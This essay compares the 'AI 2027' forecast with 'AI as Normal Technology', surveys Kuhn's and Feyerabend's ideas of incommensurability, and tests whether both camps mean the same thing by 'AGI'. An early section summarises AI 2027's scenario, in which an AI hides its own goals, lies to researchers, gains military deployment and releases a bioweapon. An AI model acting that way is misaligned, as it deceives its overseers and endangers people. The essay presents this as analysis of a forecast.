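# Do the two sides of the AI futures debate mean the same things? Incommensurability, shared words and the scoring of predictions

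## Who are the two sides, and why do they say they talk past each other?

Much of the public argument over the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is between two positions. Each has had a standard text since April 2025. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, become far more able than people and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. Two weeks later the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and its effects to take decades. Here, "fast-takeover camp" means people whose expectations resemble the first text, and "normal-technology camp" means people who lean towards the second.

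The two groups know each other well, having debated many times and signed a joint statement in November 2025. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the other side's main answer to them "mostly talks past us", and the other side complains that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the central question as a sideshow. Philosophers of science use the word "incommensurability" for two theories that lack a common measure, and the term may apply here. Whether it does matters in practice because both camps have made predictions, and if they use the same words for different things, people may still be arguing over who was right long after the events.

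### The basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finding a bug in a program. An agent is a system that works toward a goal over many steps, such as browsing websites or writing and running code, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one message at a time.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. This is hard because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. A model is a very large neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data. A company can write a document of rules and goals and train the model on it, but, as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it, "they can't check to see whether or not it worked". Its developers can only watch how the model behaves and theorise about what is going on inside.

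Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. If the loop runs fast enough, it is called an intelligence explosion. The result is supposed to be superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. The two sides dispute even this concept, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard "as incoherent as usually conceptualized".

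### Two routes from capability to consequences

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the forecast in *AI 2027* on a quantity they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. If a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI help as it would have made in a week and a half without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier takes into account the time that experiments take to run, but excludes progress from buying more computing power, which accounts for roughly half of AI's improvement.

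In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The timeline in the *AI 2027* summary then puts the multiplier at 4 when AI codes better than any human, 25 when it does AI research better than any human, and 2,000 at full superintelligence.

A multiplier of 100 speeds up progress but does not raise its limits, as *AI 2027* shows with a worked example. Suppose that with human researchers, the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halves once a year. At a multiplier of 100, it halves every 3.65 days. But if human research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, automated research runs into the same limits after 18 to 37 days. Kokotajlo and colleagues think those limits are very high.

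OpenBrain's AI then develops goals of its own and hides them, researchers catch it lying, and the company must choose between continuing to race China and slowing down. In the race ending, the AI persuades people to deploy it in government and the military, waits until there are enough robots, and releases a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, humanity survives, and a small committee of executives and officials holds power over its future. Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, or in early 2028 according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for readability. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as people in every area) when the text came out, and that the median guesses were somewhat later.

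Narayanan and Kapoor's chain has more stages, most of them outside the laboratory. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows and organisations, norms and laws change around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Their favourite precedent is the electric dynamo, which barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electricity until they had redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

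Their case for slow impact doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They write that it "is applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", and they accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they deny that capability turns into power by itself, where power means the ability to change one's environment. They draw the worry about AI as two arrows, one from capability to power and one from power to loss of control. On their account, people who hold the superintelligence view give up on stopping the first step and try to make powerful AI benevolent. They would instead focus on the first step and keep AI systems from acquiring that much power.

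The two stories differ partly because they are about different institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor write about hospitals, courts, factories and firms. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, says its case rests mostly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. Its scenario could still happen if hospitals took 30 years to change their software. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because they think it needs separate treatment. Each side could be largely right about the institutions it has studied most closely, and this would resolve little of their disagreement.

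### The reply and the reply to the reply

The AI Futures Project replied in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as Alexander's work, although it speaks for the team. "Our biggest disagreement with them is paradigmatic," the team writes, because it predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make the other side's calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant.

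Having said that the strongest response would be their entire body of work, Alexander and colleagues then go after six theses they find in the essay:

- Advanced AI will diffuse slowly.
- AI progress has strict speed limits.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- Control is enough to manage the risk, even without alignment.
- "Speculative" risks form a category of their own, which can take a lower priority.
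- There is no need to prepare for risks that are not immediate.

The last of these is partly a guess, as Alexander and colleagues acknowledged, because Narayanan and Kapoor had given no dates. They had only compared AI's further future to electricity as seen from the start of the Industrial Revolution, so Alexander and colleagues estimated the gap between industrialisation and electrification at 50 to 100 years and argued against that timeline. Their tone is combative but friendly throughout, and near the end they describe Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

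Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thanked Alexander for a good-faith effort but declined to respond point by point, because they thought they would probably end up talking past him in turn. They said that they and Alexander had quite different views of what the cruxes were. They preferred moderated conversations, and had already taken part in eight to ten of them in the previous year.

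The first example is recursive self-improvement. Alexander and colleagues were struck that what they saw as the "key point of disagreement" was "something of a sideshow" in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they hardly discuss it because it wouldn't change their conclusion. They argue that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are external, so a system can't remove them by improving its own technical design.

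This is a poor example of the two sides talking past each other, though. The AI Futures Project had addressed external bottlenecks directly. It claimed that AI companies face few bottlenecks internally, and that once they have superintelligence they can use it to deal with the rest, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The two sides disagree fairly clearly about whether enough intelligence can get round institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. That concession is hard to square with recursive self-improvement not being a crux.

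Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples are better. They found Alexander's treatment of human forecasting skill so foreign to their premises that after several readings they could not tell where the two sides agreed. They also report that the *AI 2027* group often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025, the group asks about 2035 or 2045, and counts the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of scenario forecasting "is only a meaningful activity within" the group's worldview. In their view, much depends on human and political choices that nobody has made yet, so there is no fact about 2045 to estimate in that much detail. Here the two sides do seem to disagree about what a good answer would be, and not just about which answer is correct.

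### Worldviews, and the trouble with the middle

Narayanan and Kapoor define a worldview, in the original essay and again in the guide, as consisting of "assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools, predictions, and (possibly) values". Epistemic tools are ways of finding things out, such as the probability forecasts that the fast-takeover camp relies on heavily and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly do without.

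The parts of their worldview support one another, forming what they call a tight bundle. For example, they assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for the usual patterns of diffusion to apply, and they read the current figures on AI use as showing slow adoption. That reading strengthens their assumption, but someone who starts from the opposite assumption can look at the same figures and see the fastest adoption in history. They say a worldview can seem almost tautological to the people who hold it, and that this can be true of two contradictory worldviews at once.

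This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the many attempts by commentators to find a position between the two texts. They warn that mixing parts of two different causal accounts risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and add that if their own account is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong as a whole than slightly wrong.

This is partly right. A person who expects superintelligence in 2028 and also expects hospitals, armies and ministries to carry on at their usual pace needs to explain how both can be true. But the guide itself gives a reason to think the views are less closely linked than that. Narayanan and Kapoor divide their case into an economic half (capability gains won't overcome the barriers to diffusion) and a safety half (people can control AI without solving alignment). They say the arguments for the two halves hardly overlap, so one can coherently accept either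 half without the other. Someone who accepts the economic half but worries about safety holds a middle position.

The joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025, further softened the divide between the two sides. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed it with Narayanan and Kapoor, and so did Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together. Under eleven headings they agree, among other things, that alignment remains unsolved and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Their central agreement is that AI is a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but not if strong AGI arrives and is in use within the next decade.

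The two sides still disagree widely about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. The three *AI 2027* signatories gave median dates of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also think strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory, because building it would take a long period of feedback from the real world. The *AI 2027* signatories added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which makes the boundary less sharp than the headings suggest.

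### The duck and the rabbit

In a Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel compares the two stories about AI to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument and judge which is stronger. But when reading the two stories about AI, Samuel found that each seemed to take over completely while it was in view, and took this as a clue that they were worldviews rather than sets of arguments.

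It's a good description of what reading this literature is like, but it needs some care as evidence about the two camps. Samuel's pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats extinction as close to certain. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has an ending in which people survive, and its main forecasters have signed a page of agreements with the other side. Samuel's list of what makes up a worldview includes assumptions, evidence, ways of predicting and values but, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's, leaves out vocabulary. A reader who flips from duck to rabbit and back can plainly understand both. Being unable to hold both pictures in mind at once is a limit of attention, and it doesn't show that one camp's sentences can't be translated into the other's language. Samuel goes on to recommend picking each story apart to look for faulty pieces, which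 assumes that an outsider can do it.

### Where the two sides stood in 2026

Neither side has changed its method. The AI Futures Project wrote another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain, previously the single dominant company, has two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. Narayanan and Kapoor went on applying their framework to particular cases. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a piece in February on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper and another on measuring how reliable AI agents are. In October Narayanan was still making the general case on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). He and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book, which as of September 2025 they planned to finish in late 2026 for publication in 2027.

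Narayanan has shifted emphasis on one point. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the post accompanying Narayanan's July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, "such as through recursive self-improvement". Ten months earlier, that possibility appeared only in a footnote, and the guide's main text said the thesis held even if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the first of the keynote's three arguments now includes the condition that the AI Futures Project always regarded as decisive.

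That looks more like convergence on a shared question than a failure to understand each other. Alexander and colleagues call the disagreement paradigmatic but immediately restate it as a forecast with a range of years, so they seem to use the word loosely to mean "very large". Narayanan and Kapoor mean more by "talks past us". They wrote in the original essay that the differences in worldview were "unlikely to be empirically resolved", and they think one of the other side's main activities makes no sense outside that side's assumptions. Yet they have also joined efforts to find indicators that could decide between the two views, and they put their names to a 50-year prediction. It is therefore unclear whether they mean that the conversation keeps going wrong or that the two theories have no common measure.

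## What did Kuhn and Feyerabend mean by incommensurability?

The term comes from geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits into each of them a whole number of times. Lines of 6 and 10 centimetres are commensurable because a 2-centimetre unit fits into them three and five times. The side and diagonal of a square have no such unit. If they did, the ratio of the diagonal to the side would be a fraction p/q in lowest terms, and Pythagoras's theorem would give p² = 2q². Then p would be even. Writing p as 2r gives q² = 2r², so q would be even too, but p and q can't both be even if p/q is in lowest terms.

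The two lengths can still be compared. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and anyone who wants more decimal places can work them out.

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both applied the term "incommensurability" to scientific theories in 1962, Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and Feyerabend in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*. Feyerabend used it to attack the leading accounts of how one theory explains another. The two had much in common, but Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that he had used the term more broadly and that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims.

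### Three kinds of trouble across a revolution

Kuhn came to the idea while reading Aristotle's physics as a graduate student in the 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Some passages looked like nonsense, and he couldn't believe that so capable a thinker had written them. They made sense once he stopped taking "motion" to mean only change of position, as it does in modern physics. Aristotle's word also covered growth, alteration and coming into being, so a stone moving through the air was only one kind of motion.

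In Kuhn's 1962 book, a paradigm is roughly a scientific achievement that a community takes as its model, together with the commitments it brings. Scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles inside a paradigm, and in a revolution they replace it with another. Kuhn thought that people on opposite sides of a revolution never quite make contact with each other's views, and he gave three reasons, which he thought worked together.

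The two sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Newton's critics, who had learned their physics from Aristotle or Descartes, expected a theory of motion to explain why pieces of matter attract one another, and Newton's didn't. Physicists who accepted Newton's theory stopped treating this as a proper scientific question until general relativity answered it.

Concepts change too. Scientists keep many of the old words but relate them to each other in new ways, so the same word comes to mean something different and apply to different things.

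The strangest of the three strands is about perception. A Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a heavy body kept from falling freely. Joseph Priestley saw "dephlogisticated air" where Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen. Kuhn wrote that the two sides "practice their trades in different worlds", but admitted that he couldn't explain in what sense he meant this.

Some readers took Kuhn to be denying that there is a world independent of our theories. Howard Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, finds passages for and against this reading, and suggests a more modest one on which the "world" of a theory is the set of things its terms are supposed to refer to. Kuhn was sometimes more cautious than his reputation suggests. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, he wrote that after a revolution the world of a scientist's research "will seem, here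 and there, incommensurable" with the earlier one, which is a much weaker claim than that everything changes at once.

### Shared values, different verdicts

Philosophers have since separated two theses that Kuhn combined. Semantic incommensurability means that key terms differ in meaning and nobody can translate them from one theory into the other. Methodological incommensurability means that the two sides lack shared standards for which problems matter and what counts as a good answer. Sankey's 1999 overview, *Incommensurability*, sorts most of the literature under these two headings.

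Kuhn backed away from the strong methodological version. In 1962 he had written that there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community", which sounded like relativism to many readers. But by 1977 he was listing five standards that scientists share across paradigms: accuracy, consistency, scope (how much a theory covers), simplicity and fruitfulness (roughly how much new research it leads to).

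Kuhn thought of these as values that influence a choice without dictating it. Two scientists can both want simplicity and disagree about which theory is simpler. The values can also conflict, as when one theory is simpler and its rival more accurate. No fixed ranking settles such cases, although Kuhn allowed that accuracy comes closest to being decisive. So competent people can share all five values, look at the same theories and rationally reach different verdicts. Kuhn denied only that an algorithm exists to bring them all to the same one.

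The dispute over atoms around 1900 is an example. According to Sirtes and Oberheim in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, Ludwig Boltzmann thought that a theory should give us an inner picture of the outside world, and that more abstract pictures made research more powerful. Wilhelm Ostwald thought that the atomists were inventing pseudo-problems, because no experiment could show that their hypotheses had any real content. Both men cared about experiments, but they disagreed about what else a theory was for.

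The five shared values give the two sides a loose common measure, which leaves a fairly mild version of the methodological thesis. Kuhn still had to explain why anyone should hold these particular values. Sankey counts three attempts, which appealed to the consensus of scientists, the success of scientific practice and the concept of science, and thinks none of them worked. Kuhn has little to offer against someone who doesn't care about simplicity, for example.

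### "Planet" before and after Copernicus

Kuhn spent much of his later career on the semantic thesis, which he reformulated in terms of classification. Philosophers call the result taxonomic incommensurability. Any theory comes with a way of sorting things into kinds, and people learn the names of those kinds in groups. Nobody learns "liquid" without also learning "solid" and "gas", and students learn "force" and "mass" together by working through problems with Newton's laws.

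Kuhn proposed a no-overlap principle for such terms, under which two kinds may not share members unless one kind includes the other. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, but every dog is also an animal because the kind "animal" includes dogs.

His favourite example is the change from Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, to that of Copernicus.

| Body | For Ptolemy | For Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
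| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite |
| Earth | not a planet | planet |
| Mars, Jupiter | planet | planet |

Suppose a follower of Ptolemy adds a new word, "c-planet", for what Copernicus calls a planet. Mars is now both a planet and a c-planet, but the Sun is only a planet and the Earth is only a c-planet. The two kinds overlap and neither includes the other, so the new word breaks the no-overlap principle.

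The principle matters because people who use the name of a kind expect its members to behave in certain ways. Planets, in Ptolemy's sense, orbit the Earth, and c-planets orbit the Sun. An astronomer who used both words in earnest would expect Mars to orbit both. Keeping the old word and changing the theory doesn't help either. "Planets orbit the Sun" is correct for Copernicus, but in the old vocabulary the Sun is a planet, so it would have to orbit itself. Copernicus therefore had to replace the old concept rather than add to it.

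This kind of incommensurability is local. It affects only a small cluster of terms whose definitions depend on one another. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could both predict where Mars would appear on a given night, and anyone could check which prediction was closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such predictions "fully commensurable", although the theories behind them are not.

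The no-overlap principle is too strict. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points out that legitimate scientific kinds often overlap. In the periodic table, the division into metals, semimetals and nonmetals cuts across the division into families of elements. In biology, the kinds female and mammal overlap, though neither includes the other. I think the planet example survives this objection only because its two kinds come with incompatible laws, whereas being female and being a mammal create no conflicting expectations about the same animal. The test should therefore be whether two kinds create conflicting expectations about the cases they share.

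Kuhn also insisted that people can understand what they can't translate. He learned to use Aristotle's terms as Aristotle did, much as a person becomes bilingual, rather than translating them into modern physics, and he had to keep the two vocabularies apart afterwards. A historian can explain in modern English how chemists once used "phlogiston", the substance they thought burning things gave off, and can often say what they were looking at when they used the word. But no modern term can replace it, because its meaning depended on old senses of "element" and "principle" that chemists abandoned along with it.

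### Predictions that can't contradict each other

Feyerabend's version starts from a dispute about explanation. Ernest Nagel held that a new theory absorbs an old one when scientists can deduce the old laws from the new. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain something is to deduce it. Both accounts require words to keep their meanings throughout the deduction. Feyerabend argued that words change meaning when one very general theory replaces another, including the words scientists use to report what they observe.

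Feyerabend compares observers to measuring instruments. A voltmeter's needle moves, but someone who could see only the needle and the workings of the instrument would need a theory to know that it was indicating voltage. He thinks human reports are similar. Sensations and training cause a person to say "the ball fell down", but the meaning of the sentence depends on the person's theory. To an Aristotelian it means that the ball moved towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the centre of the Earth.

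"Mass" is the standard example. In Newton's mechanics, a body has a certain mass regardless of how fast it moves. In relativity, as physicists of Feyerabend's time often presented it, a body has a rest mass m₀ and also a relative mass that depends on its speed v as measured by a given observer:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60% of the speed of light, a particle's relative mass is 1.25 times its rest mass. Suppose a Newtonian predicts a mass of 1 unit for such a particle and a relativist predicts 1.25. Feyerabend says these predictions don't contradict each other, because the Newtonian is talking about a property that the particle has by itself, while the relativist is talking about a relation between the particle and an observer. For slow bodies the two numbers are practically the same, but on his view the predictions still don't agree, because they are about different things.

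Feyerabend concluded that incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise". He later called such theories deductively disjoint, meaning that nobody can derive one from the other, and that no prediction from one is logically consistent or inconsistent with a prediction from the other. His position is more extreme than Kuhn's, since the change of meaning spreads to everything derivable from the theory. It is also narrower, because he applied it only to universal theories, which are meant to cover everything in nature. He didn't count the theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus as incommensurable.

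In the same paper, Feyerabend writes that the best replacement for an old theory is both inconsistent and incommensurable with it. But if the two theories have no logical relations, it's hard to see how they can be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's possible solution is that the theories give incompatible accounts of what exists, so at most one of them can be true. Feyerabend may well have meant this, but this reading assumes that the theories are in some sense about the same world.

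### A crucial test without a common language

Feyerabend wanted theories to be tested, so he needed to show how scientists could use an experiment to choose between rival theories whose predictions can't contradict each other. His example, which he got from the physicist David Bohm, is Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid.

1. There are two theories of heat. Classical thermodynamics deals with heat, work and temperature and doesn't mention atoms. Its second law rules out any machine that keeps turning the heat of its surroundings into work. In the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and the second law holds only on average.
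2. If the heat of the liquid keeps the particles moving, then each particle is a tiny machine of the forbidden kind. But nobody could have shown this with classical thermodynamics alone. An experimenter would have had to follow a particle's exact path, to work out its energy and the work it did against the liquid, and also to measure the heat that the liquid lost. Such measurements were impossible.
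3. In 1905 Albert Einstein used the kinetic theory to calculate something easier to measure. The average squared distance that a particle drifts along one direction is 2Dt, where t is the time elapsed and D depends on the temperature, the particle's size and how viscous the liquid is. To check this, an experimenter needs to record positions at intervals and can ignore the exact path in between.
4. Jean Perrin did the experiments between 1908 and 1911, and confirmed the predictions. Physicists came to accept that the second law in its classical form holds only for large systems.

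People had observed Brownian motion long before 1905. It became evidence against the classical theory only when a rival theory gave scientists a reason to measure it in a particular way. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should develop alternatives to a successful theory before any problems with it appear, since they may need those alternatives to discover the problems.

Sirtes and Oberheim report that Einstein also wrote beforehand that if the predicted motion occurred, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly right even for bodies visible under a microscope, and that if it didn't, this would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory. Louis Georges Gouy's earlier experiments on Brownian motion had convinced only people who already believed in atoms. After Perrin's work, even Ostwald accepted that atoms exist.

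Feyerabend used a thought experiment to explain how Ostwald and Perrin could agree that the prediction had come true even if they didn't share a language for describing the result. A robot with no sense organs has a theory and the starting conditions built into it. If it responds to a situation in the same way as trained human observers, the theory predicts well. This criterion compares only behaviour, so nobody has to settle what the robot's or the observers' sentences mean. Feyerabend admitted that the criterion was somewhat arbitrary, because people's theories affect their behaviour too.

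Both sides could read a clock and mark a position on a grid, and they seem to have meant nearly the same thing by "the particle moved this far in 30 seconds", even though they disagreed about heat and entropy. If so, Feyerabend's own best example fits Kuhn's local version of incommensurability better than it fits the claim that no consequences are comparable.

### Comparing theories by what they refer to

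Israel Scheffler made the most influential objection in 1967, using a distinction between sense and reference that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one person says the morning star has an atmosphere and another says the evening star has none, one of them is wrong, even if neither knows they are talking about the same planet. So people can compare two theories whose terms have the same reference, even if the terms differ in sense.

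Sankey, in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, adds that two claims can conflict even if their terms refer to sets of things that only partly overlap. Ptolemy's "planet" and Copernicus's "planet" refer to different sets of bodies, but both sets include Mars. "Every planet goes round the Earth" and "no planet goes round the Earth" therefore conflict over Mars, even if the first uses "planet" in Ptolemy's sense and the second in Copernicus's.

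This is a serious problem for Feyerabend, but someone still has to show that reference stays the same, or at least overlaps, when theories change. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's causal theory of reference seemed to show this. It holds that speakers attach a word to a kind of thing by pointing at samples, and later speakers inherit the reference even if their beliefs about the thing are completely different. Sankey judged this too simple. If the first use of a word fixed its reference for good, the reference could never change. A sample of gold is also a sample of metal and of yellow stuff, so pointing alone doesn't pick out one kind. And if "phlogiston" meant whatever causes burning, it would refer to something, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Philosophers have revised the theory by letting descriptions back in, but the revised versions give a less clear-cut reply to Kuhn.

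Kuhn partly agreed. In 1976 he wrote that comparing theories requires only identifying what their terms refer to. He also complained that readers had forgotten that the term comes from geometry, where the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with two equal sides is incommensurable with a side, yet "the two can be compared to any required degree of precision". But he denied that incommensurable theories can be compared point by point, with one theory including exactly the statement that the other rules out.

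In a recent defence, *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, McDowell shows that Kuhn called the causal theory a great advance and saw no conflict between it and incommensurability. An astronomer who knows which bodies Ptolemy called planets still can't use Ptolemy's concept and the Copernican one in the same piece of reasoning. McDowell concludes that astronomers couldn't choose between the two theories just by comparing both with the same observations. That seems too strong for astronomy, where both sides could check their predictions against the same positions of Mars. It is more plausible where the observations themselves involve the disputed terms.

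### Could there be an untranslatable language?

Donald Davidson made a more radical objection in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", an article from the early 1970s. If someone claims that a language is wholly untranslatable, what reason could we have to think that the noises or marks are a language at all? If the person explains examples in English, they seem to have translated them. Davidson drew the broader conclusion that it makes no sense to talk of different conceptual schemes, each organising the same experience in its own way.

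Davidson's argument counts strongly against the claim that whole languages or whole worlds are closed to each other. It has less force against the later Kuhn, who claimed only that small groups of terms resist translation. On his account, both sides share the rest of the language and can use it to explain themselves. Kuhn also thought that Davidson had confused translating with understanding. A bilingual speaker can understand a word in one language that has no equivalent in the other.

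Kuhn kept using the phrase "conceptual scheme", but he meant whatever has to be in the mind before a person can have certain beliefs, rather than a set of beliefs. Sankey, a critic of incommensurability, thinks this modest version is an unlikely target for Davidson's attack.

### Has anyone found a case?

Sankey makes a different objection, that no one has established a single case of incommensurability. Kuhn failed to understand a text by Aristotle and then succeeded, which also happens to people in ordinary conversation. He explained the episode by incommensurability, but it doesn't prove that explanation, though some of his defenders write as if he had discovered a phenomenon.

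For Sankey, whether there are any incommensurable theories depends on what the term means. If it means that nobody can compare the theories' content, Scheffler's point about reference suggests that there are few or none. If it means only that some of their terms can't be translated, there may well be cases, but then, Sankey writes, "one wonders what all the fuss was about", because scientists can still understand both theories, compare them and choose between them for good reasons.

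Paul Hoyningen-Huene and Eric Oberheim had already objected to this framing. They say that neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend ever claimed that people can't compare the content of incommensurable theories, and that Sankey therefore refutes a view nobody held. They seem right about Kuhn, at least in his later work. Sankey has the stronger case on Feyerabend, whom he quotes as saying that comparison by content "was of course out". Feyerabend did think there were other ways to compare theories, as the Brownian motion example shows.

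Sankey's second conclusion, that untranslatable terms hardly matter, is a little hasty. Kuhn eventually understood Aristotle, but until then he thought him a dreadful physicist. When two people use the same word in different senses without realising it, each may take the other for a fool, or they may think they agree when they don't. Such misunderstandings aren't permanent and don't threaten the rationality of science, but they can waste a great deal of time.

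### Neither true nor false

Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, tries to give the later Kuhn a criterion of incommensurability that doesn't depend on translation. In ordinary disagreements, one side thinks a sentence is true and the other thinks it is false. Wang proposes that two scientific languages are incommensurable when important sentences that are true or false within one are neither true nor false from the standpoint of the other. He calls this a truth-value gap.

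In Newton's physics, the sentence "event A happened before event B" is always true or false, because the whole universe shares a single order of time. In relativity, if the two events are so far apart that light could not travel from one to the other in the time between them, their order depends on the observer, so the sentence is neither true nor false unless someone specifies an observer.

In Wang's other example, a physician of traditional Chinese medicine says that an excess of yin in a patient's spleen is causing pain. A Western physician who knows nothing of the theory is more likely to wonder what the statement means than to reply that the cause is really an excess of yang.

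The proposal builds on Kuhn's late suggestion to ask whether a statement is a candidate for being true or false before asking whether there is evidence for it. Wang presents the proposal as a reconstruction from hints and says Kuhn never fully worked it out. Its advantage is that it predicts a recognisable reaction, in which people facing a truth-value gap say "that isn't a real question" rather than "that's false", as they would if they merely disagreed.

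But the reaction isn't conclusive. The Western physician might reasonably say that the diagnosis is false because yin doesn't exist. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sentence that presupposes something non-existent is false or neither true nor false. And people sometimes call a question meaningless when they understand it but dislike its implications. The relativity example is stronger because physicists can say exactly what is missing from the sentence and how to supply it.

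### Tests for the AI debate

None of these philosophers was writing about AI forecasts, and the two camps don't hold theories as precise as Newton's or Einstein's. But one can still turn the criteria into questions about the fast-takeover and normal-technology camps. Bad results on these questions would be evidence for incommensurability, though they might have another explanation, such as a merely verbal dispute.

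- **Reference:** When both camps use a word such as "AGI" or "takeover", do they apply it to the same systems or events, or at least to overlapping ones?
- **Classification:** Where their categories overlap, do the camps attach incompatible expectations to the shared cases? Could one camp add the other's term to its own vocabulary without contradiction?
- **Truth-value gaps:** Does one camp think the other's central statements are false, or that they have no answer? If the latter, can it say what is missing?
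- **Bilingualism:** Can people in one camp state the other's position in a form that the other accepts?
- **Problems and standards:** Do the camps disagree about which questions need answers, or do they share values such as accuracy and scope and weigh them differently?
- **Crucial tests:** Is there an observation that both camps would describe in the same way, that one of them predicts in advance, and that the other would struggle to explain?

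## Does "AGI" name the same thing for both sides?

The two camps have jointly signed a definition of AGI, so the term is a good case for the test of reference. Their joint statement in Asterisk defines strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen take this to describe a system, so one that a company built in its own data centres would be strong AGI even if nobody outside the company knew about it.

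Narayanan and Kapoor signed with a reservation. They think that any kind of AGI is "a joint property of the system and its environment". The fast-takeover camp treats AGI as a property of the system alone, like the number of pages in a book. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it more like a book's status as a bestseller, which also depends on readers and can't be determined by examining the manuscript.

### What the environment has to do with it

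Narayanan and Kapoor give their reasons in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), written after OpenAI released its o3 model and several commentators declared it a kind of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody at the Manhattan Project could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor such immediate effects. They argue that no single level of capability has special significance and that a system's effects depend on what people do with it after its release, so people can only decide in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

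Since they care about impact, they see promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But they say this definition describes the state of the world, and that testing an isolated system for it in a laboratory would be a category error. They give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running large experiments on people. They argue that society shouldn't and won't let AI systems do that on their own, so no AI system can do the whole job, however capable it is.

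The example is weaker than it looks, because the fast-takeover camp defines AGI by what a system could do if people let it. A surgeon who loses her licence still knows how to operate, even though she can't do her job any more.

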